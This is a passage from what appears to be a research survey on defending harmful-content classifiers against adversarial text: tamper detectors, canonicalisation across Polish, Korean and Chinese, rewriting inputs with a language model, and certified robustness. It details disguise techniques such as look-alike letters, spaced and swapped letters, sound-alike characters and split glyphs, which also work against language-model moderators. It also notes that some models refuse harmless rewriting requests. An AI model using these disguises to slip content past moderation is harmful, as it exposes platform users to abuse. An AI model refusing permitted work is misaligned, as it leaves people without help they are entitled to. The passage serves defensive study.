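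For example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a short article about an email scam. The classifier's label changed from "science and technology" to "world news", with 54% confidence. After RTD-Guard masked the suspicious tokens, the classifier gave "science and technology" 96% confidence, which left at most 4% for "world news". Confidence in "world news" therefore fell by at least 0.5, so S was at least 0.25.

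Earlier detectors masked the words that mattered most to the verdict. Zhu and colleagues argue that this causes false alarms, because in a clean text those words often carry the meaning. They say the words that look least natural in clean texts are typically names, rare entities and connecting words, and that masking these has little effect on the topic or sentiment. Masking names may have more effect in hate speech, where a harm detector's verdict can depend on the name of the targeted group.

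Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on three datasets of news and reviews with four attacks (TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TFAdjusted). With false alarms on 10% of clean texts, it caught between 96% and 100% of the adversarial texts, compared with 62% to 91% for FGWS and 91% to 100% for WDR. It had the best overall results in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and attack. RTD-Guard was only slightly more accurate than WDR but much faster, processing 2,444 news items in 35 seconds, compared with 384 seconds for WDR.

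All four attacks swap words. Zhu and colleagues left out misspellings because spell-checkers often catch them, and sentence-level rewriting because it rarely succeeds and tends to lose the meaning. The second reason is weaker now that freely available language models can reword whole articles. The method also needs a discriminator trained on the language of the text, so an English one may not work on multilingual posts.

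### Unstable embeddings

FGWS, WDR and RTD-Guard all rely on the scores that come out of the classifier. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, look inside it instead, at the vector that represents the whole text (its embedding). They expected that masking important words would move this vector further in an adversarial text than in a benign one, which is their term for clean text. GPS works as follows:

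1. Run the text through the classifier and average the vectors of its tokens in the last layer. The result is the reference embedding, e.
2. Rank the words by importance. The ranking that worked best uses gradients, which measure how much a small change in a word's vector would affect the classifier's error.
3. Mask the 20 highest-ranked words one at a time, leaving the rest of the text intact, and compute a new embedding eₖ for each masked word k.
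4. Measure the sensitivity to each word as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings: sₖ = 1 − (e · eₖ) / (‖e‖ ‖eₖ‖). If masking the word leaves the direction of the vector unchanged, sₖ is 0.
5. Arrange the sensitivities and importance scores in the order of the words, with zeros for all the words that weren't masked. A small neural network reads this sequence in both directions and classifies the text as benign or adversarial.

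Tuck and Verma illustrate the effect with "The film was severely awful", in which an attack replaces "awful" with "terrible". Masking "terrible" gives a sensitivity of 0.028, while masking "awful" in the original gives 0.014. Across their experiments, which covered three datasets, three attacks and two classifiers, sensitivity also averaged 0.028 for adversarial texts and 0.014 for benign ones. However, about one experiment in nine showed no increase.

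Masking randomly chosen words gave nearly the same ratio, with means of 0.026 and 0.013. If only the edited words were unstable, random selection should have diluted the difference, particularly in long reviews, where most of the 20 masked words would be original. The finding suggests that an attack makes the representation of the whole text less stable. A defender may therefore be able to detect an attack without locating the edits, but the mean sensitivity is little help in identifying which words the attacker changed.

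The ranking still helps with detection. Averaged over the 18 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier, accuracy was about 89% with the gradient ranking (ranging from 76% to 97%) and 78% with random words. The pattern across the words must therefore contain information that the mean doesn't.

GPS needs access to the classifier's internals, which a platform has for its own model but not for one it rents from another company. It also needs labelled adversarial texts for training, which leaves open how well it detects types of attack missing from those texts.

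### Transfer to unseen attacks

Tuck and Verma checked this by training GPS on one attack and testing it on another. The attacks were DeepWordBug, which misspells words, TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, and BERT-Attack, which swaps in words that a language model suggests from the context. The table gives F1 scores. The last column shows the scores of an older detector that measures how steeply the classifier's error can rise around a text.

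| Trained on | Tested on | GPS, training attack | GPS, new attack | Older detector, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | DeepWordBug | 0.904 | 0.915 | 0.836 |
| DeepWordBug | TextFooler | 0.943 | 0.875 | 0.829 |
| TextFooler | BERT-Attack | 0.904 | 0.839 | 0.839 |
| BERT-Attack | TextFooler | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.829 |
| DeepWordBug | BERT-Attack | 0.943 | 0.649 | 0.839 |
| BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | 0.844 | 0.862 | 0.836 |

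GPS transferred well in five of the six cases. In the sixth, it was trained on misspellings and tested on contextual word swaps, and its score fell from 0.943 to 0.649. If half of the test texts were adversarial, as in the training data, a detector that flagged every text would have scored 0.667.

GPS and the older detector have almost the same average score on new attacks, about 0.84. Their worst scores are 0.65 for GPS and 0.83 for the older detector, so the older one generalises better in the worst-case sense that Chai and colleagues proposed. However, the older detector does worse than GPS when the dataset changes. For instance, after training on business reviews, it scored 0.755 on film reviews, while GPS scored 0.878.

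Tuck and Verma attribute the drop to DeepWordBug being the weakest of the three attacks, which would make it poor preparation for a stronger one. Another of their results suggests that DeepWordBug's misspellings also leave a different kind of trace from word swaps. For the two word-swapping attacks, the rankings that were better at finding the edited words also gave more accurate detection. DeepWordBug showed no such link, and on IMDb reviews even randomly chosen words gave an accuracy of 93% to 94%.

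To cover many attacks, an earlier project, *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), published about 1.5 million adversarial texts, which 12 attacks had produced against three classifiers. Three of the six source datasets contain abusive comments or tweets, so this is more direct evidence about harmful text than the other experiments. The tamper detectors combined surface features (such as punctuation), the probability of each word under a language model, and the attacked classifier's internal activity. For attacks on RoBERTa, the best detector for each abuse dataset was right 91% to 93% of the time, with clean and adversarial texts weighted equally.

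Those detectors had seen every attack during training. Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2022) also tested attacks left out of training in *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, a paper on the first version of the dataset. They report that detection generalised to these attacks and call this promising for new attacks in the wild. However, all 12 attacks edit characters or words, so a left-out attack is still fairly similar to those used in training. The GPS results show that detection can fail to generalise even from misspellings to word swaps.

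Asthana and colleagues also asked people to judge a sample of the edited texts. The judges still found about 81% of the abusive texts toxic, but only about half of the sentiment texts kept their original label. This supports the weaker form of Invariance 1, which only requires the edited text to remain harmful.

### Texts far from the decision boundary

Most attacks stop as soon as the verdict changes, so the edited text tends to lie just past the decision boundary between the two verdicts, where the classifier is nearly undecided. For example, classifier confidence was 56% for the edited comedy review and 54% for the email-scam article. Zhu and colleagues and Tuck and Verma both cite this closeness to the boundary as a reason adversarial texts are fragile. If every attack produced such texts, a defender could detect tampering just by looking for uncertain verdicts.

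Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, showed that adversarial texts tend to lie near the classifier's decision boundary because attacks stop searching once the label changes. They let the attacks continue until the classifier was confident in the wrong label, usually at least 90%. The extra edits did little damage to the meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated how well the meaning was preserved at 3.96 for ordinary adversarial texts from SST-2 and 3.90 for those far from the boundary.

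The next table shows how this affected detection on SST-2, with BERT as the classifier. Each figure is the percentage of adversarial texts caught when the detector also flags 10% of clean texts.

| Detector | TextFooler | TextFooler, far from boundary | BAE | BAE, far from boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 64 | 31 | 45 | 13 |
| RDE | 63 | 32 | 44 | 20 |
| FGWS | 63 | 62 | 38 | 20 |
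| Improbable wording | 31 | 42 | 20 | 26 |
| ADDMU | 67 | 62 | 46 | 51 |

RDE flags texts whose internal representations are unlike those of clean training texts. On ordinary adversarial texts it did no better than flagging whatever the classifier was unsure about, and it lost about half of its detections once the classifier was confident. This suggests that it had mostly been detecting uncertainty. It still caught 20% to 32% of adversarial texts, while random flagging would catch only 10% at the same false-alarm rate. Yin and colleagues are therefore too harsh in describing such results as worse than random guessing because the F1 scores fell below 0.5.

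FGWS remained effective against TextFooler but not against BAE. A language model's estimate of the wording's improbability became more useful for detecting both attacks, presumably because the longer searches introduced stranger words. Moving away from the boundary can therefore weaken one sign of tampering while strengthening another.

ADDMU, the detector that Yin and colleagues propose, looks for verdicts that are fragile even when the classifier is confident. It first masks random tokens in 100 copies of the text. If y is the original label and p_y(xᵢ) is the classifier's confidence in it for copy xᵢ, the data uncertainty is:

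DU(x) = the average of 1 − p_y(xᵢ) over all the copies

ADDMU then runs the unmasked text ten times with random parts of the network switched off, and measures how much the predictions vary. For both quantities, it calculates how unusual the value would be for a clean text, then combines the two results. ADDMU caught nearly as many of the far-boundary texts as of the ordinary ones in most tests, and sometimes more. The exceptions were mainly in a task that compares pairs of sentences, where its detection rate against TextFooler fell from 69% to 54%. It also runs the classifier over a hundred times per text, which would be expensive for a large platform.

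The experiments with WDR, RTD-Guard and GPS used standard attacks that stop once the verdict changes, so they don't show how well these methods would detect text pushed further past the classifier's decision boundary. WDR seems the most vulnerable, since its clearest signal is a verdict that flips when one word is removed. Mosca and colleagues expected that defences like WDR could lead to attacks that don't depend on a few words. An attacker who knows the defence could design such an attack deliberately.

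Some of the texts that tamper detectors miss may not be adversarial. Yin and colleagues asked people to relabel texts that BAE had edited. On SST-2, these people judged that the sentiment had changed in 60% of the texts ADDMU missed, compared with 14% of those it caught. In one missed text, BAE had replaced "a bright sheen" with "a bad sheen". The classifier's new prediction was correct, so there was no reason for it to be fragile.

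### From a tamper verdict to a decision about harm

Whether someone has edited a text and whether it is harmful are separate questions. People mistype words, write in dialect or use a second language without trying to evade anything, and a model trained on standard English may treat their words as rare or out of place. FGWS and RTD-Guard avoid some of these false alarms because they flag a text only if changing the suspicious words also shifts the classifier's confidence. A typo in a message about dinner plans would usually not shift it, but a dialect word that the classifier wrongly associates with abuse could still cause a false alarm.

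None of these experiments separately measured false alarms on innocent typos or dialect. TCAB's clean texts include tweets and news comments, which presumably contain both, but most of the other results come from reviews and news articles. The false alarm rate on a real platform could be quite different.

Even the false alarm rates in the experiments would be too high for automatic removal. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 posts are adversarial, and a tamper detector catches 98% of them but also flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 980 adversarial posts and 9,900 others, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks. Rusert showed that attackers can also trigger false alarms on purpose, with edits that set off tamper detectors without changing the classifier's correct label.

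A platform can still use a flag as a reason to look more closely. It could send the post to a moderator, or try to undo the edits and run the harm detector again. Xie and colleagues also suggest identifying the attack method. If many accounts post texts edited by the same method, they may belong to one coordinated campaign.

A post without a flag isn't necessarily harmless either. An unedited, openly abusive message has no traces of tampering, and a fluent rephrasing may leave none. For example, "You aren't very bright, and we'd all be happier if you left" contains only common words that fit their context. None of the attacks in these experiments rephrased whole sentences, so the high detection rates don't show how well detectors would catch posts like that one.

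## Restoring edited text to a standard form before classifying it

A tamper detector can flag a post as edited but not as harmful. Canonicalisation is meant to undo the edits so that the harm detector can classify the original wording. A platform can apply it to every post, suspicious or not.

Suppose a function c reduces texts to a canonical form, and F is any harm detector. If c gives the clean text x and the adversarial text x′ the same form, F must score them alike:

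if c(x) = c(x′), then F(c(x)) = F(c(x′))

Restoring text to a standard form with a function c requires no special training, because the detector receives the same input for the plain and edited versions. Their shared score is right only if the detector recognises the plain wording (Invariance 2). The defence also depends on finding a suitable c, which is feasible for many misspellings but not for paraphrases. For paraphrases, c would have to map all texts with the same meaning to one representative text, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

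### Undoing three edits in order

In this example, someone has disguised the insult from the first section in three ways. The first "o" is a Cyrillic letter, there are spaces between the letters, and two letters have swapped places.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Edited post | Yоu are an i d o i t and nobody wants you here. |
| Unicode folding | You are an i d o i t and nobody wants you here. |
| Spacing repair | You are an idoit and nobody wants you here. |
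| Spelling recovery | You are an idiot and nobody wants you here. |

The clean text passes through all three steps unchanged, so both versions get the clean text's score of 0.91. The order of the steps matters because a spelling corrector that ran first would receive five one-letter words and correct none of them.

Detectors need to standardise characters first because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, allows many different sequences of numbers to look the same on screen and includes invisible characters, as *When Vision Fails* (2023) points out. Unicode's own rules for merging equivalent characters treat the Cyrillic and Latin "o" as different letters, so the detector of AI-generated text described in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) first uses a hand-made table to replace look-alikes. It then standardises punctuation, strips accents, deletes invisible formatting characters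 and collapses extra spaces. Cleaning only the incoming texts worked best, because cleaning the training texts as well removed the disguised examples that the detector had been learning from.

### Stability and fidelity

Correcting misspellings is harder than Unicode folding because a misspelling can have several plausible originals. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) places a word recogniser in front of a classifier of film reviews. For each word, the recogniser receives the first letter, the last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between. "Idiot" and "idoit" are therefore the same input, so swapping inner letters has no effect. With the recogniser, a BERT classifier labelled 88.3% of reviews correctly, with or without such swaps.

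If an attacker drops, adds or replaces a letter, the recogniser has to predict the original word from the rest of the sentence. Pruthi and colleagues let the attacker choose the most damaging single edit of any kind, which cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. The recogniser raised accuracy to 75.0%, compared with 67.0% for an existing spell-checker.

The version of the recogniser that recovered the most words wasn't the most robust. When the recogniser met an unfamiliar word, one version consulted a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, while another replaced the word with "a". The version with the larger vocabulary got 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 10.6% for the version that used "a", but its accuracy under attack was lower, at 73.0% compared with 75.0%. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by the recogniser's sensitivity. If n misspellings of a sentence lead to u different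 outputs, the sensitivity is u/n, averaged over sentences. A recogniser that always makes the same mistake has low sensitivity and gives the attacker fewer outputs to choose from. Sensitivity was 14.7% for the version with the larger vocabulary and 11.3% for the one that used "a".

In moderation, however, an unfamiliar word may be a new insult, and no detector can find it once "a" has replaced it. On unedited text in a task that compares sentences, the replacement also removed correctly spelled names and lowered accuracy from 89% to 84%.

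*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a conflict between stability and fidelity. A method is stable if it gives all variants of a text the same standard form, and has high fidelity if it gives texts with different meanings different forms. Mapping every text to the same form would be perfectly stable, but a classifier could then no longer tell harmful text from harmless text. Leaving every text unchanged would have perfect fidelity but offer no protection against edits.

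Their method sorts the 100,000 most common words into clusters and gives each cluster one form. "Hate" and "have" can both become "hae" if someone drops a letter, so full stability requires them to share a cluster. "I hate you" and "I have you" would then look the same to the detector. The method balances the two aims by maximising a weighted sum:

Φ = γ × Fid + (1 − γ) × Stab

Stab = −Σ ρ(w) × (number of forms that typos of w can reach)

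Fid = −Σ ρ(w) × (squared distance between w and the average of its cluster)

ρ(w) is the frequency of the word w, each word has its own unit vector, and the cluster average gives common words more weight. If only two words are counted, merging them reduces fidelity by 0.5 when they are equally common, but by only 0.02 when one is 99 times as common as the other. The method therefore tends to merge rare words into common ones, and it replaces every word in a cluster with the most common one. That is reasonable for general use but risky for harm detection, because an insult is often rarer than the harmless words it resembles.

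Restoring text to a standard form can give a guarantee that covers a whole family of attacks. Jones and colleagues allowed one typo inside every word, which gives even "the movie was miserable" over 400 million variants. Most of these variants map to a few standard forms, so they could check every form instead of searching for a successful attack. With this defence, BERT classified an average of 71.3% of texts correctly across six language tasks under the worst allowed typos. Without a defence it scored 6.6%, and with a word recogniser like Pruthi's it scored 35.3%, both against a limited search that may have missed worse typos. The 71.3% is a true worst case of the kind Gen(D) describes, but only for this family of typos. The defence also lowered accuracy on clean text from 86.2% to 76.1%.

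### What a reader sees or hears

An attacker who disguises a word usually keeps its appearance or its sound, so a defender can build the standard form from either. *When Vision Fails* describes a simple visual method of drawing the text as an image and running character-recognition software on it. Invisible characters disappear because they leave no mark on the image, and the software will usually read a Cyrillic "о" as a Latin one. If the software misreads ordinary text, it introduces new errors.

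A model can also read the image of the text directly. *Language Modelling with Pixels* (2022) introduced PIXEL, which was more robust than BERT to most of the character edits that Eger and Benz had collected. Similar images are still different inputs, so equal scores are likely but not guaranteed, and they depend heavily on how close the resemblance is. *Pixel-TTS* (2026) compared a speech synthesiser that reads characters with one that reads images. At the heaviest setting for look-alike letters, the word error rate was 120% for the character-based model and 35% for the image-based one (the rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors). When digits replaced letters, the rates were 101% and 77%. The image-based model lost most of its advantage because a "3" looks only roughly like an "E".

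Sound is especially useful in Chinese, where many characters share a pronunciation. People write "spicy chicken" (là jī) for "rubbish" (lā jī), for example. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cloak!*, restore such words in three steps:

1. Link characters that sound the same if tones are ignored, or that speakers of some dialects confuse.
2. Find every string in the post that could sound like an entry in a list of toxic words.
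3. Have a language model compare the sentence with and without each replacement, make the one that raises its probability most, and repeat until no replacement raises it.

The third step is essential because "clean" (gān jìng) also matches "troll" (gàng jīng). On a collection of disguised Chinese posts, replacing every match restored 78% of the disguised characters, but only 10% of the replacements were correct. With the language model, 90% of the replacements were correct, and the method restored 64% of the disguised characters. Because the result now depends on context, the same disguised word can end up with different forms in different sentences, which reduces stability in exchange for greater fidelity.

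Ma and colleagues also replaced the links between similar sounds with links between similar shapes, and the rest of the method worked without changes. But the method can only restore words on the list. That is a serious limit, according to *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of communities around romance games aimed mainly at women. Nearly 40% of the toxic passages it found on the Chinese platform Weibo used some form of disguise, and community slang and memes alone accounted for 26%. The study proposes converting posts to their pronunciation to catch sound-alikes, and keeping a separate word list, updated weekly, to catch slang.

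### Polish, Korean and Chinese

The edits that readers tolerate depend on the writing system, and so does the harm that converting text to a standard form can do. Removing accents does little harm in English, but in Polish it turns "court" (sąd) into "orchard" (sad).

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, built a canonicaliser for a Polish harm detector. It replaces look-alike letters, closes up spaced-out words, shortens repeated letters and turns digits back into letters, but leaves accents, web addresses and real numbers unchanged. They tested it on 520 harmful prompts under six attacks. The detector gives a separate verdict for each of five kinds of harm. The table shows how many verdicts differed from those on the clean text, and the F1 score averaged over the five kinds, which was 0.496 on clean text.

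| Attack | Changed verdicts, without → with | F1, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 5.5% → 0% | 0.477 → 0.496 |
| Digits for letters | 7.1% → 2.4% | 0.415 → 0.471 |
| Inserted spaces | 10.0% → 2.4% | 0.409 → 0.485 |
| Repeated letters | 14.6% → 3.0% | 0.296 → 0.476 |
| Missing accents | 2.6% → 2.6% | 0.486 → 0.486 |
| Several edits combined | 12.4% → 7.8% | 0.343 → 0.426 |
| Average | 8.7% → 3.0% | 0.405 → 0.473 |

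The result for look-alike letters is what the principle predicts when c works perfectly. It is less convincing evidence about real attackers, because the canonicaliser reverses edits that the team made itself. Górski and colleagues call the test "a partly closed loop" for this reason, and three of the six attacks also appeared in the detector's training. The weaker result for combined edits is probably a better guide to how well the method would work against a determined poster. All 520 prompts are harmful, so the test can't show whether the canonicaliser makes harmless text look harmful.

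Writers can disguise a word in more ways in Korean because its alphabet, Hangeul, groups letters into square syllable blocks. A writer can change one letter of a block while keeping its sound or general look. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) collects such tricks from reviews on travel and map sites and uses them to build KOTOX, a dataset of harmless and toxic sentences with disguised versions of each. The table gives the error rate of a detector trained on the disguised text, with English equivalents as examples.

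| Type of edit | Example | Error rate | Why Korean readers can follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | krazy kat | 27% | Many syllables sound nearly alike |
| Appearance | h@te sp33ch | 29% | Blocks split into simple shapes |
| Other scripts or languages | see you mañana | 29% | Readers know Latin letters and basic Chinese characters |
| Syllable order and spacing | fnuny sentnece | 35% | Readers take in whole syllables, and spacing varies anyway |
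| Added symbols and emoji | symbols around the word "fool" | 36% | Not specific to Korean |

Each sentence combines two to four types of edit, so the rates don't isolate the effect of any one type. Still, the highest rate is for the only type that would work in any language. Deleting all symbols would undo those edits, but would also remove emoji that stand in for words.

People restored the Korean text much more accurately than models did. Lee and colleagues scored the restored sentences out of 100 by how many short character sequences they shared with the originals. Three native speakers averaged 82. A fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, scored 36, and GPT-4.1 scored 53 when given five examples. Newer models may do better, but a canonicaliser this inaccurate would rarely give two versions of a post the same form. Training the detector on disguised text was more effective.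 A multilingual model trained only on plain text had an F1 score of 95 on plain text and 54 on disguised text, and training on disguised text raised its score on such text to 90. However, the same rules produced the training and test sentences, so the result is little evidence of how well the detector would handle unseen attacks.

In Chinese, a writer can split a character into its parts, so that 加 ("add") becomes 力 ("strength") followed by 口 ("mouth"). The writer can also replace those parts with similar-looking symbols from another script. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied both edits to 980 posts and tested 12 recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The edited characters remained legible, and two annotators correctly identified 99% of them without context.

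Each test compared a model's verdicts on the original and edited versions of the same post, with everything else held constant. Over 176,916 comparisons, the models kept 75.7% of their correct verdicts after the edits. They missed harmful posts 6.1 percentage points more often and wrongly flagged harmless or unclear ones 4.7 points more often. Overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, because many wrong verdicts also became right. Some of the lost verdicts therefore reflect borderline cases, and the annotators often disagreed about the labels too.

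Showing the models an image instead of text helped with only one of the two edits. On a smaller, balanced set of posts, the share of correct verdicts that survived was:

| Input | Characters split into parts | Parts replaced from other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 83.6% | 76.2% |
| Image | 78.1% | 80.7% |

The image figures cover ten models and the text figures twelve, so small differences may not mean much. But the pattern makes sense, because a Japanese symbol that resembles part of a Chinese character is a different symbol in text but nearly the same shape in an image. A split character has to be put back together in either format. *MIXAR* (2026), a language model that reads text as pixels, had a related difficulty with fine detail. Its smaller version did worse than a comparable text-based model on Chinese, Japanese and Korean because its coarse image patches lost some strokes. A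 version four times as large closed the overall gap on languages from its training data.

Wang and colleagues also asked each model to write out what it saw and what the message meant before judging it. The models read and recovered the message but still gave the wrong label in 27% to 39% of cases, depending on how strictly the researchers scored the written answers. The models also mislabelled about 35% of the unedited posts in the balanced set, and even perfect restoration would not correct either kind of error.

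### Rewriting the input with a language model

Purification replaces hand-written rules with a language model. The model rewrites the post once, and the detector classifies only the rewrite. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, traces the idea to a method that hides some words and uses a masked language model to fill the gaps. A modern language model can rewrite the whole text, so in principle it can handle misspellings, synonyms and paraphrases even when the attack that produced them is unknown.

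Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Text Purification*, used GPT-3.5 to rewrite news articles that TextFooler had edited. Their best result raised a BERT classifier's accuracy from 19.4% to 81.3%, but the prompt told GPT-3.5 the correct label and asked for a sentence that the classifier would put in that category. A real platform doesn't know the correct label, so the relevant figure for moderation is the 52.7% they got with a plain request for a paraphrase. That is still better than the 34.9% they list for the older mask-and-fill method.

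The examples show that a rewrite can restore the correct label without restoring the original text. In the article about an email scam from the previous section, the rewrite kept the phrase "hoax battalion leiter", but the classifier still recognised the topic. Another article originally reported that consumer prices fell as a rise in energy costs reversed. The rewrite attributed the fall to a significant increase in energy costs, but the classifier still correctly labelled it "business" with 99.9% confidence. Topic labels can survive errors like these, but a verdict on harm may not, because it can depend on a single word.

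*ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), a more recent purifier, made this kind of change. It uses DeepSeek-Reasoner to check a text for suspicious characters, words and structure, and then write a cleaned version with an explanation. On three sets of short texts, it lowered the average success rate of one attack on GPT-3.5 from 37% to 24%. In a mostly positive film review that ended "I hate the movie", it changed "hate" to "love" because the word didn't fit the context. Guan and colleagues count this as a success because it restored the original label. But the attack had reversed the meaning of the sentence, so the edited review wasn't an adversarial text under the definition in the first section. A purifier that made the same change to a hostile sentence at the end of a friendly post would remove the harmful content before the detector could classify it.

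*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains why purifiers tend to soften text. An ideal purifier weighs each possible original x₀ against the text z that it received:

p(x₀ | z) ∝ p(z | x₀) × p(x₀)

The first factor on the right is how likely the edits are to turn x₀ into z, and the second is how common x₀ is in the purifier's training text. If a garbled word could equally well have been an insult or a harmless word, the purifier outputs the more common one, usually the harmless word. Safety training can also bias the purifier toward harmless text. Becker and colleagues suspected that safety training had toned down the paraphrases in their attack experiments, and it may have the same effect on a defender's model.

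Softening does less damage in a chatbot, which answers only the milder request. On a social media platform, the detector checks the milder version, but readers see the original post. If the purifier turned "You are an idoit and nobody wants you here" into "You're being silly, and people would like some space", the detector would correctly approve the rewrite, and the insult would still appear on the site.

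Some models refuse to rewrite the text. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to turn toxic posts into polite ones and had to discard the posts that the model wouldn't rephrase. A platform could send such posts to a moderator, but a refusal doesn't prove that a post is harmful, because models also refuse harmless requests that contain sensitive words.

A rewrite can also be too faithful, for instance by turning "Someone should unalive you" into "Somebody ought to unalive you". The purifier would have to both recognize the euphemism and make the sentence more explicit by replacing "unalive" with "kill".

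A platform can reduce the risk of softening by scoring both the original post and the rewrite, and using the higher score:

score(x) = the larger of F(x) and F(c(x))

At the same threshold, purification then can't make the detector miss a post it would otherwise have caught. However, any rewrite that makes a harmless post sound harmful adds a false alarm, and clean and edited versions of a post may again get different scores even if their rewrites match.

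## Voting over random edits, with a provable guarantee

A purifier gives the detector a single rewrite, and a bad rewrite can lead to a wrong verdict. A defender can instead make hundreds of random variants of a post, run the detector on each and take the majority verdict. Random edits are much cruder than a language model's rewrites, but the defender knows their exact probabilities and can use them to prove that a few changes to the post won't change the majority verdict.

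Researchers call such a proof a certificate. If B(x) is a defined set of edited versions of the text x, a certificate guarantees that

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in B(x)

For example, if B(x) contains every text that differs from x in at most three words, the certified radius is three. The guarantee holds for every attack that stays inside the set, including attacks not yet invented. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the detector labels correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound on accuracy under the worst attack within the set, while accuracy under any tested attack within the set is an upper bound.

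A platform sees only the edited post, but that post's certificate can also cover the original. If the certificate covers three changed words, any original within three words of the edited post would have received the same verdict. A detector that would have caught the original (Invariance 2) therefore catches the edited post too. The proof doesn't need Invariance 1, because it covers every edit in the set, whether or not the edit keeps the meaning.

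### Bounding the output over every substitution

Jones and colleagues could certify a detector against typos because millions of misspellings reduce to a few standard forms. Synonyms are harder to reduce this way. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) considered giving each word the same form as its synonyms. But those synonyms have synonyms of their own, so 19,122 of 50,000 words would have shared one form, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Checking every version of a text separately is also impossible, because the median IMDb review had 10³¹ versions under the substitutions they allowed.

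They calculated limits on the model's output instead:

1. For each word, take the vectors of the word and all its permitted substitutes, and record the lowest and highest value of each number in them.
2. In each layer of the network, work out the lowest and highest value that every number could take, given the ranges from the layer before.
3. If the correct label wins even in the worst case at the end, no combination of substitutions can change the verdict.

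For example, if a is between 1 and 2 and b is between 0 and 3, then 2a − b is between −1 and 4. The true range may be narrower, because the substitute that gives the highest a may not give the lowest b. So the method can fail to certify a robust text, but it never certifies one whose label an allowed substitution could change.

Jia and colleagues also trained their models to improve these worst-case limits. Their best model for IMDb had a certified accuracy of 74.2% and an accuracy of 75.0% under a strong search attack, so its true worst-case accuracy lies between those figures. A model of the same type with ordinary training had a certified accuracy of 0.1% and an accuracy of 7.9% under the attack. The robust training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81%.

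The ranges widen with every layer, so the method can't be used for large models. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the ranges become too loose to be useful for BERT.

### Voting over random synonyms

Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by treating the detector as a black box. It adds random changes to the input many times and takes the most common verdict. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, applied this idea to synonyms:

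1. Give each word a synonym list, which contains the swaps open to the attacker, and a replacement list of up to 100 related words for the defence.
2. Swap every word in the post for a random entry from its replacement list, which may be the word itself, and run the detector.
3. Repeat this many times and record the share of votes for each label.
4. Calculate how far any permitted attack could shift those shares.

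The last step depends on how much the replacement lists overlap. If an attacker swaps a word for its synonym, the defence draws from the synonym's list, but most of the entries are the same. Whenever the draw comes from the shared part, the swap makes no difference to what the detector receives. Let o₁ be the overlap for the first word that the attacker changes, as a share of the list and assuming the least favourable synonym, and so on for all R changed words. Then no label's share of the votes can shift by more than

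1 − o₁ × o₂ × … × o_R

With only two labels, the verdict is safe if the winning label's share exceeds 0.5 plus this amount. For example, if an attacker can change ten words with an overlap of 98% each, the maximum shift is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.18, so the winner needs more than about 68% of the votes. A certificate is possible even when the attacker may change every word in a long review, because words in a small group of synonyms share the same replacement list, so their overlap is 1.

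With BERT as the detector, SAFER certified 87.35% of IMDb reviews against changes to any or all of their words. The TextFooler attack had cut an undefended BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. Certified accuracy depended heavily on the data. A smaller network reached 81% on IMDb but only 25% on Amazon reviews, where the method of Jia and colleagues reached 14%.

Longer replacement lists overlap more, but they make the random copies resemble the original less. For the smaller network on IMDb, certified accuracy was 66% with lists of 20 words, 81% with lists of 100, and 65% with lists of 1,000 because clean accuracy had dropped to 68%.

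SAFER's guarantee covers only swaps from the defender's synonym list, so it doesn't cover misspellings or replacements that a language model suggests from the context.

### Voting over random masks

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RanMASK, a method that removes the need for a list. RanMASK hides most of the words in a post at random and has the detector classify what remains. The detector is trained on texts with the same share of words hidden. RanMASK takes the majority verdict over 1,000 of these partly hidden copies, and uses another 5,000 to calculate the certificate.

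Suppose an attacker changes "idiot" to "nitwit". Every copy in which this word is hidden looks the same as it would have for the unedited text, so it gets the same vote. The attacker can influence the votes only of copies in which an altered word is visible.

Suppose the post has L words, each copy keeps k of them, and the attacker has altered d. There are C(L, k) ways to choose k words out of L, and C(L − d, k) of these avoid all the altered words. The chance that a copy shows at least one altered word is therefore

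Δ = 1 − C(L − d, k) / C(L, k)

A 20-word post has 4,845 possible copies with four words visible. If the attacker changes one word, that word is hidden in 3,876 of the copies and visible in the other 969, so Δ is 969/4,845, or 0.20.

The conservative form of the certificate assumes that the attacker flips the vote on every copy that shows an altered word. If p is the share of votes for "harmful" on the clean text, p − Δ must be above 0.5 to guarantee the verdict. RanMASK's condition, in the last column, is easier to meet.

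| Altered words | Δ | Votes needed, conservative | Votes needed, RanMASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | more than 70% | more than 62.5% |
| 2 | 0.37 | more than 87% | more than 79% |
| 3 | 0.51 | impossible | impossible |

The verdict can't be certified against three altered words, even if the detector labels every copy "harmful", because more than half of the copies would show at least one of those words.

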